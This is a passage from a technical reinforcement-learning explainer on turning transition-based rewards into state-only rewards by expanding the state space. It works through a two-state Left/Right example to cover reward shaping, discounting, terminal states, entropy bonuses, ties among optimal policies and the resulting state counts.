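$$\hat Q(x,a) = \hat R(x) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q\bigl((s,a,s'),a'\bigr),$$

and substitute the proposed formula on the right. The maximum becomes R(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a'), and its average over s' is Q(s,a) by the original Bellman equation. The right-hand side is therefore R̂(x) + γQ(s,a), as it should be, and the Bellman equation has no other solution. The proof also covers policies that act differently in different copies of a state, because the maximum ranges over those too. Since R̂(x) is the same for every action, each copy of s ranks the actions as s does, which is the basis for comparing the two sets of optimal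 policies.

The rule gives the values already found for the expanded Left/Right example: 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737 for start(Left) and 1 + 0.9 × 4.737 = 5.263 for (Left, move, Right). Expanding the state space multiplies the differences between action values by γ. In Left, moving is worth 0.526 more than staying in the original MDP, but only 0.474 more in the expanded one.

With Ma and Yu's correction, which divides every reward by γ, the return from x is R̂(x)/γ + G, which equals G if the run begins in a start state. In the example, the agent collects 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111 at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the value of start(Left) returns to 5.263. Values in the middle of a run still differ from the original ones because the agent has yet to collect the reward for its last move. (Left, move, Right) is worth 1.111 + 4.737 = 5.848, whereas Right was worth 4.737.

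One could instead leave the rewards unchanged and divide the value of the start state by γ at the end. Ranking policies requires neither correction. The scale matters for comparing a value with a fixed amount, such as the price of entering the game, and for many risk measures.

Longer delays work the same way, as long as the state records the rewards the agent has earned but not yet received. *RUDDER* (2018) describes an extreme case, in which the agent receives all its reward at the end of the sequence. Enriching the state this way keeps the process Markov and doesn't change the optimal policies. With discounting, a reward that arrives k steps late has to be divided by γᵏ to keep its weight. At γ = 0.9, a ten-step delay means multiplying the reward by about 2.87.

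### The delay as rescaling plus shaping

There is another way to derive these identities, and it explains more clearly what goes wrong when a run ends. Keep the expanded states and compare two ways of paying the agent. It can receive R̂(x') for the step from x to x', which is payment on time, or it can receive R̂(x) for being in x, which is the state-only reward. Define φ(x) = R̂(x)/γ. Then

$$\hat R(x') = \frac{\hat R(x)}{\gamma} + \gamma\varphi(x') - \varphi(x),$$

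because γφ(x') is R̂(x') and the other two terms cancel. The on-time reward is the state-only reward divided by γ, plus a term of the form γφ(x') − φ(x).

Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping, and φ is the potential. Designers use it to give a learning agent early hints about which states are promising. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function φ. They also proved that, conversely, an added reward of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look optimal, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

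The proof of the half that matters here is a cancellation. Add up the discounted shaping terms along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\varphi(x_{t+1}) - \varphi(x_t)\bigr] = -\varphi(x_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two cancel. The remainder depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. The handout for MIT's *6.7950 Fall 2022* (2022) gets the same result from the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, where shaping turns V(s) into V(s) − φ(s). It adds that if the shaping term is the only reward, every policy is equally good. A problem set for Stanford's *CS234* derives the corresponding result for optimal action values, which become Q(s,a) − φ(s).

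Applying the theorem to the conversion shows that the on-time return G equals the return under R̂/γ minus R̂(x₀)/γ. Multiplying by γ and rearranging gives Ĝ = R̂(x₀) + γG, the identity derived above.

The conversion needs both operations because no potential can replace the division. The Left/Right example shows that rescaling is not a special case of shaping, although the course notes *Inverse RL* list it as one. Doubling all rewards leaves the reward for staying at 0, so a potential with the same effect would need γφ − φ = 0 in both states, which makes φ zero in both. A zero potential adds nothing to the reward for moving, so it cannot double that reward. Rescaling preserves optimal policies because multiplying every return by the same positive number does not change their order.

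The converse half of the theorem concerns additions that must be safe in every MDP. Other changes can be safe in a particular MDP. For instance, changing the reward for staying in Left from 0 to −5 leaves "always move" as the only optimal policy, although no combination of shaping and rescaling produces that change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

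### Moving value from one state to another

Recent papers use shaping to solve MDPs, and their tools are well suited to the conversion. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation that raises the value of one chosen state by δ under every policy and leaves the values of all other states unchanged. The operation adds δ to the reward of every action in the chosen state, and reduces the reward of every action in the MDP by γδ times the probability that the action leads to the chosen state.

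Applying this operation once converts the Left/Right example. We start with on-time payment on the six expanded states, choose (Left, move, Right), and set δ = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111.

| Decision | Reward on time | Reward after the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Move, from any copy of Left | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1.111 = 0 |
| Stay or move, from (Left, move, Right) | 0 | 0 + 1.111 = 1.111 |
| Any other decision | 0 | 0 |

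The result is Ma and Yu's corrected state-only reward. The value of (Left, move, Right) has risen from 4.737 to 5.848, and all other values are unchanged. A larger problem would require repeating the operation for every expanded state x, with δ = R̂(x)/γ.

Mustafin and colleagues prove that the operation preserves all advantages. An action's advantage relative to a policy is the gain from taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, show that exactly one of the reward functions reachable from a given one by such operations has optimal values that are all zero. They call it the normal form. In it, each action's reward is its advantage relative to an optimal policy, so picking an action with reward 0 in every state gives an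 optimal policy.

For the original Left/Right problem, the normal form of the reward is 0 for moving, −0.526 for staying in Left and −0.474 for staying in Right. The corrected state-only reward has the same normal form in all three copies of each state, because the copies differ only in the reward still to be received, which normalising removes. Without Ma and Yu's division by γ, the values for staying would be −0.474 in Left and −0.426 in Right, so the uncorrected reward belongs to a different family even though it has the same optimal policies.

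The correspondence extends to the intermediate steps of value iteration. According to *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025), the algorithm picks the same greedy policy at every round before and after an advantage-preserving change. This requires matching starting values, so if the original MDP starts from zero, the version with the corrected reward must start from R̂(x)/γ. If both start from zero, the expanded version is one round behind, so its values after round k + 1 are R̂(x)/γ plus the original values after round k.

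Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent learning by trial and error with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but has the potential added to its initial action values. So a learner with the corrected state-only reward can start with Q̂(x,a) = R̂(x)/γ instead of 0 to match one that receives its rewards on time. The designer already knows R̂(x), so this takes little extra work.

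### A discount factor of zero

At γ = 0, an agent maximizes only its next reward. In the original example, it moves out of Left because a reward of 1 is better than 0. In the expanded MDP, Q̂(x,a) equals R̂(x), so all actions tie in every state and every policy is optimal. Dividing the rewards by γ can't fix this because γ is zero. For a small positive γ, the best action still has the highest value, but only by a small margin. At γ = 0.01, a difference of 1 between two original action values becomes 0.01, and a solver that is accurate only to within 0.05 can miss it. Dividing the rewards by γ restores the difference.

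The intermediate-state construction has no net delay at any positive γ. At γ = 0 it fails too, because it divides by √γ, but a slightly different version still works. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses the same kind of intermediate state to handle discount factors that vary between transitions. One half of each step has a discount of 1 and the other half has the transition's full discount, and the original states keep their values exactly.

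For rewards, one can put the 1 on the way into pre(s,a,s') and γ on the way out. The agent collects R(s,a,s') there with no rescaling, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$\hat V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\hat V(s')\bigr],$$

which is the original equation and makes sense at γ = 0. The catch is that the solver has to accept a discount factor that varies with the state.

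### Episodes that end

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of decisions or when the agent reaches a goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that planners and learning algorithms set the value of a terminal state to zero, since the agent takes no action there and the state has no reward. After the last-transition conversion, however, the terminal state holds the reward for the final decision, and setting its value to zero discards that reward. An agent with N decisions would receive rewards for only the first N − 1 and be indifferent about the last. With a single decision from Left, moving should give a reward of 1 and staying a reward of 0, but both give 0.

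In Hahsler's version of the four-by-three board, which rewards moves instead of squares, the conversion stores the +1 and −1 rewards in the exits. If the solver gives both exits a value of zero, only the number of moves matters, so an agent next to the bad exit will walk into it.

The shaping formula shows where the money went. Over a finite run, the potentials no longer cancel completely. Grześ derives

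$$U_\varphi = U + \gamma^N\varphi(s_N) - \varphi(s_0),$$

where U is the return without shaping, U_φ is the return with it, and s_N is the state where the run ends. The starting potential is harmless, but the agent's actions influence where it ends up, so the terminal potential can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. Shaping turns these rewards into 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless goal whenever γ is above 10/99. At γ = 0.9, the comparison is 900 against 109.

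Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. This does not work for the conversion, which needs a potential of R̂/γ to move the rewards onto states. The terminal term is then γᴺ × R̂(x_N)/γ, or γᴺ⁻¹R̂(x_N), which is the final reward at its original weight. The course notes *Reward Shaping* allow the potential to change over time, so one could use R̂/γ up to the last step and zero there. But the final reward would then stay on its transition, so the reward function would no longer be state-only.

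The remedy is to give the agent its reward in the final state. If the solver sets the value of terminal states to zero, the designer can add a step from the old final state to a new one with no reward. In the Washington slides, the rewards of the exit squares already count, so their version of the board does not have this problem.

The effect of losing the last reward depends on the length of the episode and the discount. At γ = 0.9, that reward has a weight of 0.387 in an episode of ten decisions and about 0.00003 in one of a hundred. Without discounting, it always has full weight. Grześ also counts a state as terminal if the learner cuts the run off there, so a step limit causes the same loss as a real ending.

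Logged data can produce terminal states by accident. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) studies a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In its tabular version, a state that recorded transitions enter but never leave has its value fixed at zero, so it acts as a terminal state. After a last-transition conversion, a rare transition that appears only at the end of a recording would create such a state. That state would hold the transition's reward, but its value would still be fixed at zero.

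The same paper shows that multiplying all rewards by c > 0 and adding a constant b multiplies all advantages by c, provided there are no terminal states. With true terminals, the added constant changes the optimal policy. This agrees with Grześ's formula, because adding b at every step is shaping with a constant potential of −b/(1 − γ), which is not zero at the end of the episode. The rescaling part of the conversion is therefore safe in episodes of any length, and only the shaping part needs care.

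White represents the end of an episode differently, as a transition back to the starting state with a discount of 0. In White's example, a chain of three states, the agent gets −1 per step and finishes by going right from the third state. After the last-transition conversion, the agent receives the reward for the finishing move after the discount of 0 has been applied, so that reward adds nothing to the return. Every finishing run on this chain loses the same −1, but a positive reward for finishing would also be lost.

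Applying the zero discount factor one step later doesn't help. By then the agent is in a copy of the first state, making the first decision of the next episode, so the zero would make all its actions there look equally good. With an intermediate state, the agent first collects the reward for the finishing move, and the zero applies as it leaves for the new episode.

### A bonus for randomness

Some reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, to keep the agent exploring. The entropy of a policy in state s is

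$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log m if it chooses evenly among m actions. The agent maximises the discounted sum of r_t + αH_t, where α sets the weight of the bonus and H_t is the entropy of the decision at time t.

In the last-transition construction, the rewards arrive one step late but the bonus doesn't, because the algorithm adds it when the agent decides. The total is

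$$\hat R(x_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma r_t + \alpha H_t\bigr] = \hat R(x_0) + \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl[r_t + \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}H_t\Bigr].$$

The agent therefore behaves like one in the original MDP with an entropy weight of α/γ, which makes it too random. A policy that is optimal for the expanded problem is usually not optimal for the original one, unlike in the cases without a bonus. In the Left/Right example with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy moves out of Left with probability 0.632 in the original MDP and 0.620 in the expanded one. This error is small, but at γ = 0.5 the effective weight is 2α. Dividing the rewards by γ or multiplying α by γ removes the problem.

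Adding intermediate states preserves the entropy-regularized objective exactly. The agent makes its original step-t decision at time 2t, when the discount is (√γ)²ᵗ = γᵗ, so the entropy bonus keeps its original weight, as the rewards do. Each intermediate state has only one action, so the policy's entropy there is zero and adds no bonus.

This last point fails if the software requires every action to be available in every state. If all m actions do what "continue" does, the agent can choose evenly among them and receive an entropy bonus of α log m in each intermediate state for a choice that has no effect. White also uses a uniform policy in the intermediate states, though in a setting without entropy bonuses. If the run never ends, the extra bonus is the same for every policy and does no harm. In the Left/Right example with α = 1, it would add 6.58 to every value, which is more than the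 agent can get from the actual rewards. If the episode's length depends on the agent, the bonus would reward it for not finishing. The designer should switch the bonus off in intermediate states.

### Average reward

In some problems, rewards are not discounted and a policy is judged by its average reward per step over a very long run. A one-step delay has no effect on this average. For example, the policy of always moving has an average reward of 0.5 in both the original MDP and the expanded one. The sums of the original and delayed rewards over T steps differ by at most one reward, so the difference between their averages goes to zero as T grows.

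Dividing the rewards by γ is wrong for the average-reward objective because it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.556, although it does not change which policy is best. A formula from White relates this objective to the discounted one. The average of a policy's discounted values, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it in the long run, equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For always moving, the original values give (5.263 + 4.737)/2 = 5, which is 0.5/0.1. In the expanded space, the uncorrected values of the two states that the agent keeps visiting, 4.737 and 5.263, also average 5. With the correction, they average 5.556.

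Intermediate states halve the average reward per step because the agent spends every other step in one of them. With the rewards at their original size, it collects 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and averages 0.25. White's proof accounts for the same doubling in the number of steps by renormalising the long-run share of time in each original state over the original states alone, so that it matches the share in the original MDP. The halving applies to every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking, and averaging over decisions instead of steps restores the original average.

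### Discounts that are not exponential

All the corrections so far rely on a one-step delay reducing a reward by the same fraction whenever it happens. This holds for exponential weights because γᵗ⁺¹/γᵗ is always γ. With the weights 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting, the fraction gets smaller with each step. The first step of delay halves a reward, the next removes a third of what is left, and the one after that a quarter.

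Suppose that an agent with these weights can have 1 now or 1.8 one step later.

| Payment | Value of taking 1 | Value of waiting for 1.8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.8 × 1/2 = 0.9 | Take 1 |
| One step late | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 1.8 × 1/3 = 0.6 | Wait for 1.8 |

The conversion has reversed the agent's preference. No constant factor can fix this, because multiplying both late values by the same number leaves 0.6 ahead of 0.5. The reward at time t would have to be multiplied by (t + 1)/t, which is 2 at time 1 and 1.5 at time 2, so the state would have to include the time. It is simpler to change the weights so that a payment at time t in the expanded MDP gets the weight that a payment at time t − 1 had before.

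Intermediate states also delay payment, since the agent receives the payment for decision t at time 2t + 1. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the delay happens to be harmless, because the weight at time 2t + 1 is 1/(2t + 2), exactly half the weight at time t. Every return halves, and the agent still takes the 1. But with weights of 1/(1 + 3t), for example, an agent paid on time will wait one step only for a reward more than 4 times as large, while with intermediate states it will wait for one more than 2.5 times as large. For discounts like these, the designer has to assign the weights by decision, so that a payment at time 2t + 1 keeps the weight that the original problem gave to time t.

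## Whether the optimal policies stay the same

The exercise on aimacode asks for a new MDP whose optimal policies "correspond exactly" to those of the original. This could mean at least four things:

- some optimal policy of the original MDP is still optimal after the conversion;
- every optimal policy of the original MDP is still optimal;
- the optimal policies of the two MDPs match one to one;
- the conversion keeps the whole ranking of policies, including the bad ones.

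Whether the optimal policies stay the same depends on the construction. The table applies when 0 < γ < 1 and episodes never end, because delaying the reward can cause other problems when γ is 0 or episodes are finite.

| Claim | Last-transition | Intermediate-state, one action in each added state | Intermediate-state, all actions in each added state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some optimal policy carries over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
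| Every optimal policy carries over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal policies match one to one | Only without ties | Yes | No |
| The ranking stays the same | Yes, among lifted policies | Yes | Yes, ignoring choices in added states |

### Which expanded policies are optimal

In the last-transition construction, Q̂(x,a) = R̂(x) + γQ(s,a) for every copy x of s, so x and s have the same optimal actions. A policy of the expanded MDP is therefore optimal if and only if, in every copy of s, it picks only actions that are optimal in s.

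A lifted policy is therefore optimal exactly when the original policy is.

Ma and Yu's 2018 theorem gives every original policy a counterpart in the expanded MDP with the same distribution of returns. The theorem doesn't rule out some other expanded policy that beats all the counterparts, but the action values do. From x, no policy can get more than R̂(x) + γV(s), and the counterpart of an optimal policy gets exactly that. Two other results by Ma and Yu also leave open the possibility of a better policy. The corollary in their 2016 paper considers only expanded policies that ignore the previous state, and the theorem in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) covers only the counterparts, which that paper calls "policy lifts".

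One can also prove the result with MDP homomorphisms, which map an MDP onto a smaller, equivalent one. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the idea to Ravindran and Barto (2001) and states that lifting a policy from the smaller MDP to the larger one preserves its value, and that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. Here, the map would send each triple to its current state. This works if the agent receives its rewards on time. It doesn't quite work with state-only rewards, because a homomorphism merges only states with equal rewards, and (Left, move, Right) has a reward of 1 while the other copies of Right have 0. The shaping argument from the previous section accounts for this difference.

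### What happens when actions tie

An optimal policy of the expanded MDP has to pick an optimal action in every copy of a state, but it doesn't have to pick the same one in each copy. This makes no difference if each state has only one optimal action. If two actions tie for optimal in some state, the expanded MDP can have many more optimal policies than the original.

An agent can choose among the optimal actions separately in each state, as Batra points out in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026), so we can count the optimal policies by multiplying. Suppose that state s has k(s) optimal actions and c(s) copies. The numbers of deterministic optimal policies are then

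$$N = \prod_s k(s), \qquad \hat N = \prod_s k(s)^{c(s)}.$$

A small change to the Left/Right example produces a tie. Suppose staying in Right earns r instead of 0. Starting in Right, an agent that stays there forever collects r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, and one that always moves collects 90/19 ≈ 4.737. The two are equal if r = 9/19 ≈ 0.474. Moving is still strictly better in Left, so the original MDP has two deterministic optimal policies. Both always move out of Left, and they differ only in whether they always stay in Right or always leave it.

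The expanded MDP has three copies of Right: start(Right), (Left, move, Right) and (Right, stay, Right). Staying and moving are both optimal in each copy, so there are 2³ = 8 optimal policies. Only two are lifted, because the other six stay in some copies of Right and move in others.

Reward labels don't help here because the state Right still needs three of them: 0 at the start of a run, 1 after arriving from Left, and 9/19 after staying. There are again eight optimal policies.

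### Projecting a policy back

Under one of the six new policies, the agent stays in Right once and then leaves. It stays in start(Right) and (Left, move, Right), and moves in (Right, stay, Right). No stationary policy of the original MDP can do this, because the agent would have to act the same way every time it is in Right. An agent that remembers its last step can do it in the original MDP.

Any policy of the expanded MDP can be projected in this way. At the start of a run, the agent takes the action that the expanded policy assigns to start(s). After that, it looks up the action for the triple of its previous state, previous action and current state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) uses the same idea for rewards that may depend on the whole sequence of states so far. It shows that the possible runs of the two processes match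 one to one, and that a stationary policy of the expanded MDP has the same value as the history-dependent policy it describes. In the last-transition construction, the values differ by a factor of γ because of the delay.

We can check that staying once is optimal in the original MDP. Starting from Left, the agent earns 1 for moving, 9/19 for staying in Right and 0 for moving back, and then repeats the cycle. Its return is

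$$\frac{1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{9}{19}}{1 - 0.9^3} = \frac{100}{19} \approx 5.263,$$

which is the optimal value of Left.

The extra policies therefore change what the agent does without raising its expected return. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a more general result. Under mild assumptions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart, possibly random, that takes each action in each state as often as the original does, if we discount later visits. Expected return depends only on these discounted frequencies, so it is the same for both policies.

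An agent that stays once on every visit to Right moves one step later, so its discounted frequencies of staying and moving are in the ratio 1 to 0.9. The counterpart therefore stays in Right with probability 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526. The expected returns match even without the tie. If staying in Right earns nothing, both policies have an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9³) ≈ 3.690 from Left.

The policy with memory always stays exactly once, whereas the random policy leaves immediately on 47% of its visits to Right, stays exactly once on 25%, and stays longer on the rest. The random policy's probability of staying also depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.5 it would be 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667.

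Someone who solves the expanded MDP and wants an ordinary policy for the original can usually skip this calculation. If the solution is optimal in every expanded state, they can use the action it assigns to any one copy of each original state. Each of these actions is optimal in the original state, so the resulting policy is optimal too.

### Judging policies only from the start

So far, an optimal policy has had to maximize the return from every state. But a designer may care only about the return from the starting state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* evaluates policies this way. A policy's actions in states the agent never reaches then don't affect whether it is optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stays in its first state forever, so no reward function can make one policy better than another if they differ only in the second state.

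Expanding the state space adds states that the agent may never reach. In the Left/Right example without the tie, suppose that every run starts in Left. The original MDP has one deterministic optimal policy, always moving, which reaches both states. The expanded MDP has five states, since we can leave out start(Right) when no run begins there. An agent that always moves reaches only three of them: start(Left), (Left, move, Right) and (Right, move, Left). It never reaches (Left, stay, Left) or (Right, stay, Right), so its choice of action in those two states doesn't affect its return, and the expanded MDP has four deterministic optimal policies.

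With the tie, there are ten optimal policies, compared with two in the original. Four leave Right at once, four stay there forever, and two stay once and then leave. The first two groups are larger because the agent leaves two expanded states unvisited under those policies but only one under the third group.

When we turn an expanded policy into an ordinary one, we should take the action for each original state from a copy that the expanded policy reaches. Suppose a solver returns a policy that moves in the three states it reaches but stays in (Left, stay, Left), which it never reaches. If we took the action for Left from that copy, the agent would never leave Left and would earn nothing. If we use only reached copies, every original state the new policy leads to has a usable copy, because the new policy takes an action that the expanded policy also takes, and the expanded policy reaches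 all the possible next states.

### Intermediate states give an exact match

When the expansion adds intermediate states, the agent makes decisions in only one copy of each original state. The action values there don't change, because two steps of the new Bellman equation reproduce the original equation. This holds whether the added states are pre(s,a,s') or post(s,a).

Busa gives each pre-state only one action, so a policy of the new MDP consists only of a choice for each original state. Every stationary policy of one MDP therefore matches exactly one stationary policy of the other and has the same value in every original state. The optimal policies also match one to one, even when there are ties. This one-to-one match depends on each pre-state having only one action.

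If the intermediate states offer every action, the optimal policies no longer match one to one, but only because policies can differ in the actions they choose in those states. White calls these choices "irrelevant" and compares policies only on the original states. The Left/Right example has four intermediate states with two actions each, so every optimal policy becomes 2⁴ = 16 policies that behave identically in the original states.

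The table shows the number of deterministic optimal policies in each version of the example.

| Problem | Original | Last-transition | Intermediate-state, one action | Intermediate-state, both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie, judged from every state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Tie in Right, judged from every state | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| No tie, judged from Left only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Tie in Right, judged from Left only | 2 | 10 | 2 | 32 |

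The extra policies in the last-transition column can differ in observable behavior, such as how long the agent stays in Right, but those in the last column never do.

### The ranking of all policies

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This matters if the agent can't find an optimal policy.

In the last-transition construction, a return of G from s becomes R̂(x) + γG from a copy x of s. The reward R̂(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so the difference in value between any two lifted policies is γ times the difference between the original policies. The policies therefore keep the same order, including ties, whether we compare them from one state, from every state or from a random start. Larger differences in value also remain larger than smaller ones.

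The expanded MDP also ranks policies that the original doesn't have. Without the tie, the values from Left and start(Left) are:

| Policy | Value of Left | Value of start(Left) |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| Stay in Right once per visit, then leave | 3.690 | 3.321 |
| Move out of Left, stay in Right | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in Left | 0 | 0 |

The second policy needs memory in the original MDP. Including it in the ranking doesn't change the order of the other policies, and no policy that needs memory in this way can rank above the best lifted policy. Intermediate states with one action each add no new stationary policies, and every policy keeps its original value.

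### What the new reward functions can express

Under the last-transition construction, state-only rewards on the expanded MDP can produce exactly the behaviour that transition-based rewards on the original MDP can, even though the expanded MDP has more states. A state-only reward on the expanded MDP assigns one number to each triple (u, b, s), just as a transition-based reward does. It also assigns a number to each start state, but the agent collects that number whatever it does, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

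Adding intermediate states doesn't let a designer express anything that transition-based rewards can't. Even if the original states also have rewards, a reward of f(s) in s and h(s,a,s') in pre(s,a,s') has the same effect as a transition-based reward of f(s) + √γ h(s,a,s').

The gain over state-only rewards on the original states can be large. Batra asks how much one could learn about an environment's transition probabilities by seeing the optimal actions for every reward of a given form. In one example, two environments have states 0 and 1 and actions a and b. In both, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1 from either state. Under a state-only reward, b is therefore optimal everywhere if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is optimal everywhere if state 0 does. The two environments have the same optimal actions for every state-only reward, even though their transition probabilities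 differ.

A transition-based reward can separate the two environments. Taking a in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Suppose this action earns 4 if the agent lands in state 1 and −1 if it lands in state 0, and nothing else earns anything. The action's expected reward is 0 in the first environment, where all actions tie, and 1 in the second, where a is strictly better than b in state 0. After the last-transition conversion, the 4 and the −1 are the rewards of the expanded states (0, a, 1) and (0, a, 0), so a state-only reward can now separate the environments too.

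### A task that stays out of reach

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes a task that none of the three forms of reward can express. The task has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two of the four deterministic policies that take a different action in each state. The paper compares this to "exclusive or" (XOR).

In the Left/Right example, the designer accepts the policies "stay in Left, move out of Right" and "move out of Left, stay in Right". Under either policy, the agent ends up in the same state wherever it starts, and remains there. The designer rejects always moving, which keeps the agent switching between states, and always staying, which leaves it where it started.

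Suppose some reward makes both accepted policies optimal from every state. One of them stays in Left and the other moves, so both actions are optimal in Left. The same is true of Right. Any policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal, so always moving and always staying are optimal too. The same result follows from the counting formula. With two states and two actions, there can be one, two or four optimal policies, and if there are two, they must agree in one of the states, which the accepted policies don't.

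The paper also considers a weaker requirement, under which the accepted policies may have different values as long as each has a higher value than every rejected policy. Some tasks are possible only under this weaker requirement. In the paper's example, a designer who accepts three of the four policies can't make exactly those three optimal, but can rank the fourth below them by giving lower rewards for the action it always takes.

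The weaker requirement doesn't help with XOR. If one accepted policy is optimal and the other isn't, we can improve the other by changing its action in a single state. The changed policy either always moves or always stays, and both of those are rejected, so a rejected policy is at least as good as an accepted one.

Expanding the state space doesn't help either. Any state-only reward on the six expanded states is equivalent to a transition-based reward on the original two states. If such a reward makes the lifted versions of both accepted policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in every expanded state. All 64 deterministic policies of the expanded MDP are then optimal, including the lifted versions of the two rejected policies.

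The problem also arises outside specially designed examples. The same paper tests random sets of accepted policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and finds inexpressible sets in nearly all the settings it tries. The share of expressible sets falls as the accepted policies become less alike.

For the same reason, no state-only reward on the triples can require the agent to use its memory. Staying in Right once and then leaving is optimal only if both actions are optimal in Right, and in that case leaving at once and staying forever are also optimal. If the expanded MDP has only one optimal policy, it must be a lifted policy.

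When rewards depend on more of the past than the last transition, two copies of the same state can have different sets of optimal actions, which can't happen in the last-transition construction. In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches a certain state. From its starting state, one action gets it there with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. Before the agent has earned the reward, the second action is strictly better. If it returns to the starting state afterwards, it has nothing left to earn, so the two actions are equally good.

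A designer who wants the agent to use its memory can also keep the triples but make the reward depend on the next action. For instance, the agent could earn 1 for choosing "stay" in state (Left, move, Right) and 1 for choosing "move" in state (Right, stay, Right). This is a state-action reward on the expanded MDP, so making it state-only would require a second expansion.

XOR needs a different kind of objective. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses several reward functions and accepts a policy if its expected return under each one reaches a fixed threshold. Miura proves that this can separate any set of accepted deterministic policies from the rejected ones, provided that no accepted policy has the same discounted state-action frequencies as a rejected one.

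Miura solves XOR with two rewards. One action earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the other action earns 0 on both. The two thresholds set a lower and an upper limit on how often the agent takes the first action, with later steps discounted.

We can do the same in the Left/Right example by counting moves, if runs are equally likely to start in Left and Right. The expected discounted number of moves is 0 for always staying, 10 for always moving and 0.5 for each of the two accepted policies, so requiring at least 0.25 and at most 5 accepts only those two. After the last-transition conversion, both rewards are state-only, and because they arrive one step later, the limits become 0.225 and 4.5.

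## How many states are added and what they cost

Expanding the Left/Right example increases the number of states from two to six, which hardly matters. In a larger problem, the same construction can multiply the number of states by several hundred. An algorithm avoids some of the extra computation if it uses the fact that all copies of a state have the same transition probabilities.

### Counting the states

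With n states and m actions, there are n²m triples (s, a, s'). The last-transition construction therefore has at most n²m + n states, including the start states. The version with pre(s, a, s') has the same maximum, because it adds one state per triple to the n original ones.

A problem reaches this maximum only if every action can lead from every state to every other. With K supported transitions, both constructions need K + n states. In a deterministic world, each action has one outcome in each state, so K = nm and the total is nm + n. Using one intermediate state post(s,a) per state-action pair also gives nm + n states, whether or not the world is deterministic. Labeling states with rewards gives at most n times the number of different reward values, counting the 0 that labels the start of a run.

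For example, suppose a robot on a 10 by 10 grid can try to move in four directions. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits the outer wall, it stays where it is and gets a reward of −1. Every other transition earns 0.

| Construction | Upper limit | Limit for the grid | Actual number for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every triple, plus start states | n²m + n | 40,000 + 100 | 40,100 |
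| Supported triples, plus start states | K + n | 1,200 + 100 | 1,292 |
| One state per state-action pair, plus the original states | nm + n | 400 + 100 | 500 |
| Reward labels | n × number of reward values | 200 | 136 |

There are 1,192 supported triples instead of 1,200 because, in a corner, two of a move's three outcomes can both be hitting a wall. There are only 136 labelled states because the robot can receive −1 only on the 36 squares along the wall.

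Reward labels reduce the number of states much less in the shop example from the earlier sections. The shop has 14 supported transitions and 13 different rewards. Only the reward 0 repeats, and the transitions that earn it end with different stock levels, so no two transitions can share a labelled state. Labels give 15 states, compared with 17 for the supported triples and start states. Ma and Yu's general formula for the size of the state space counts every combination of previous state, action, current state and reward. It gives 354 states for the shop and 80,100 for the grid, so most of the apparent growth comes from counting combinations that never occur.

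### Merging copies and losing recurrence

Ma and Yu (2019) give a rule for shrinking the expanded space. Under a fixed policy, they call two states "isotopic" if both have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each state outside the pair. Merging isotopic states leaves the distribution of the reward sequence unchanged. They also prove that two expanded states are isotopic if they share a current state and a reward, which is easier to check. Merging by this condition gives exactly the reward labels.

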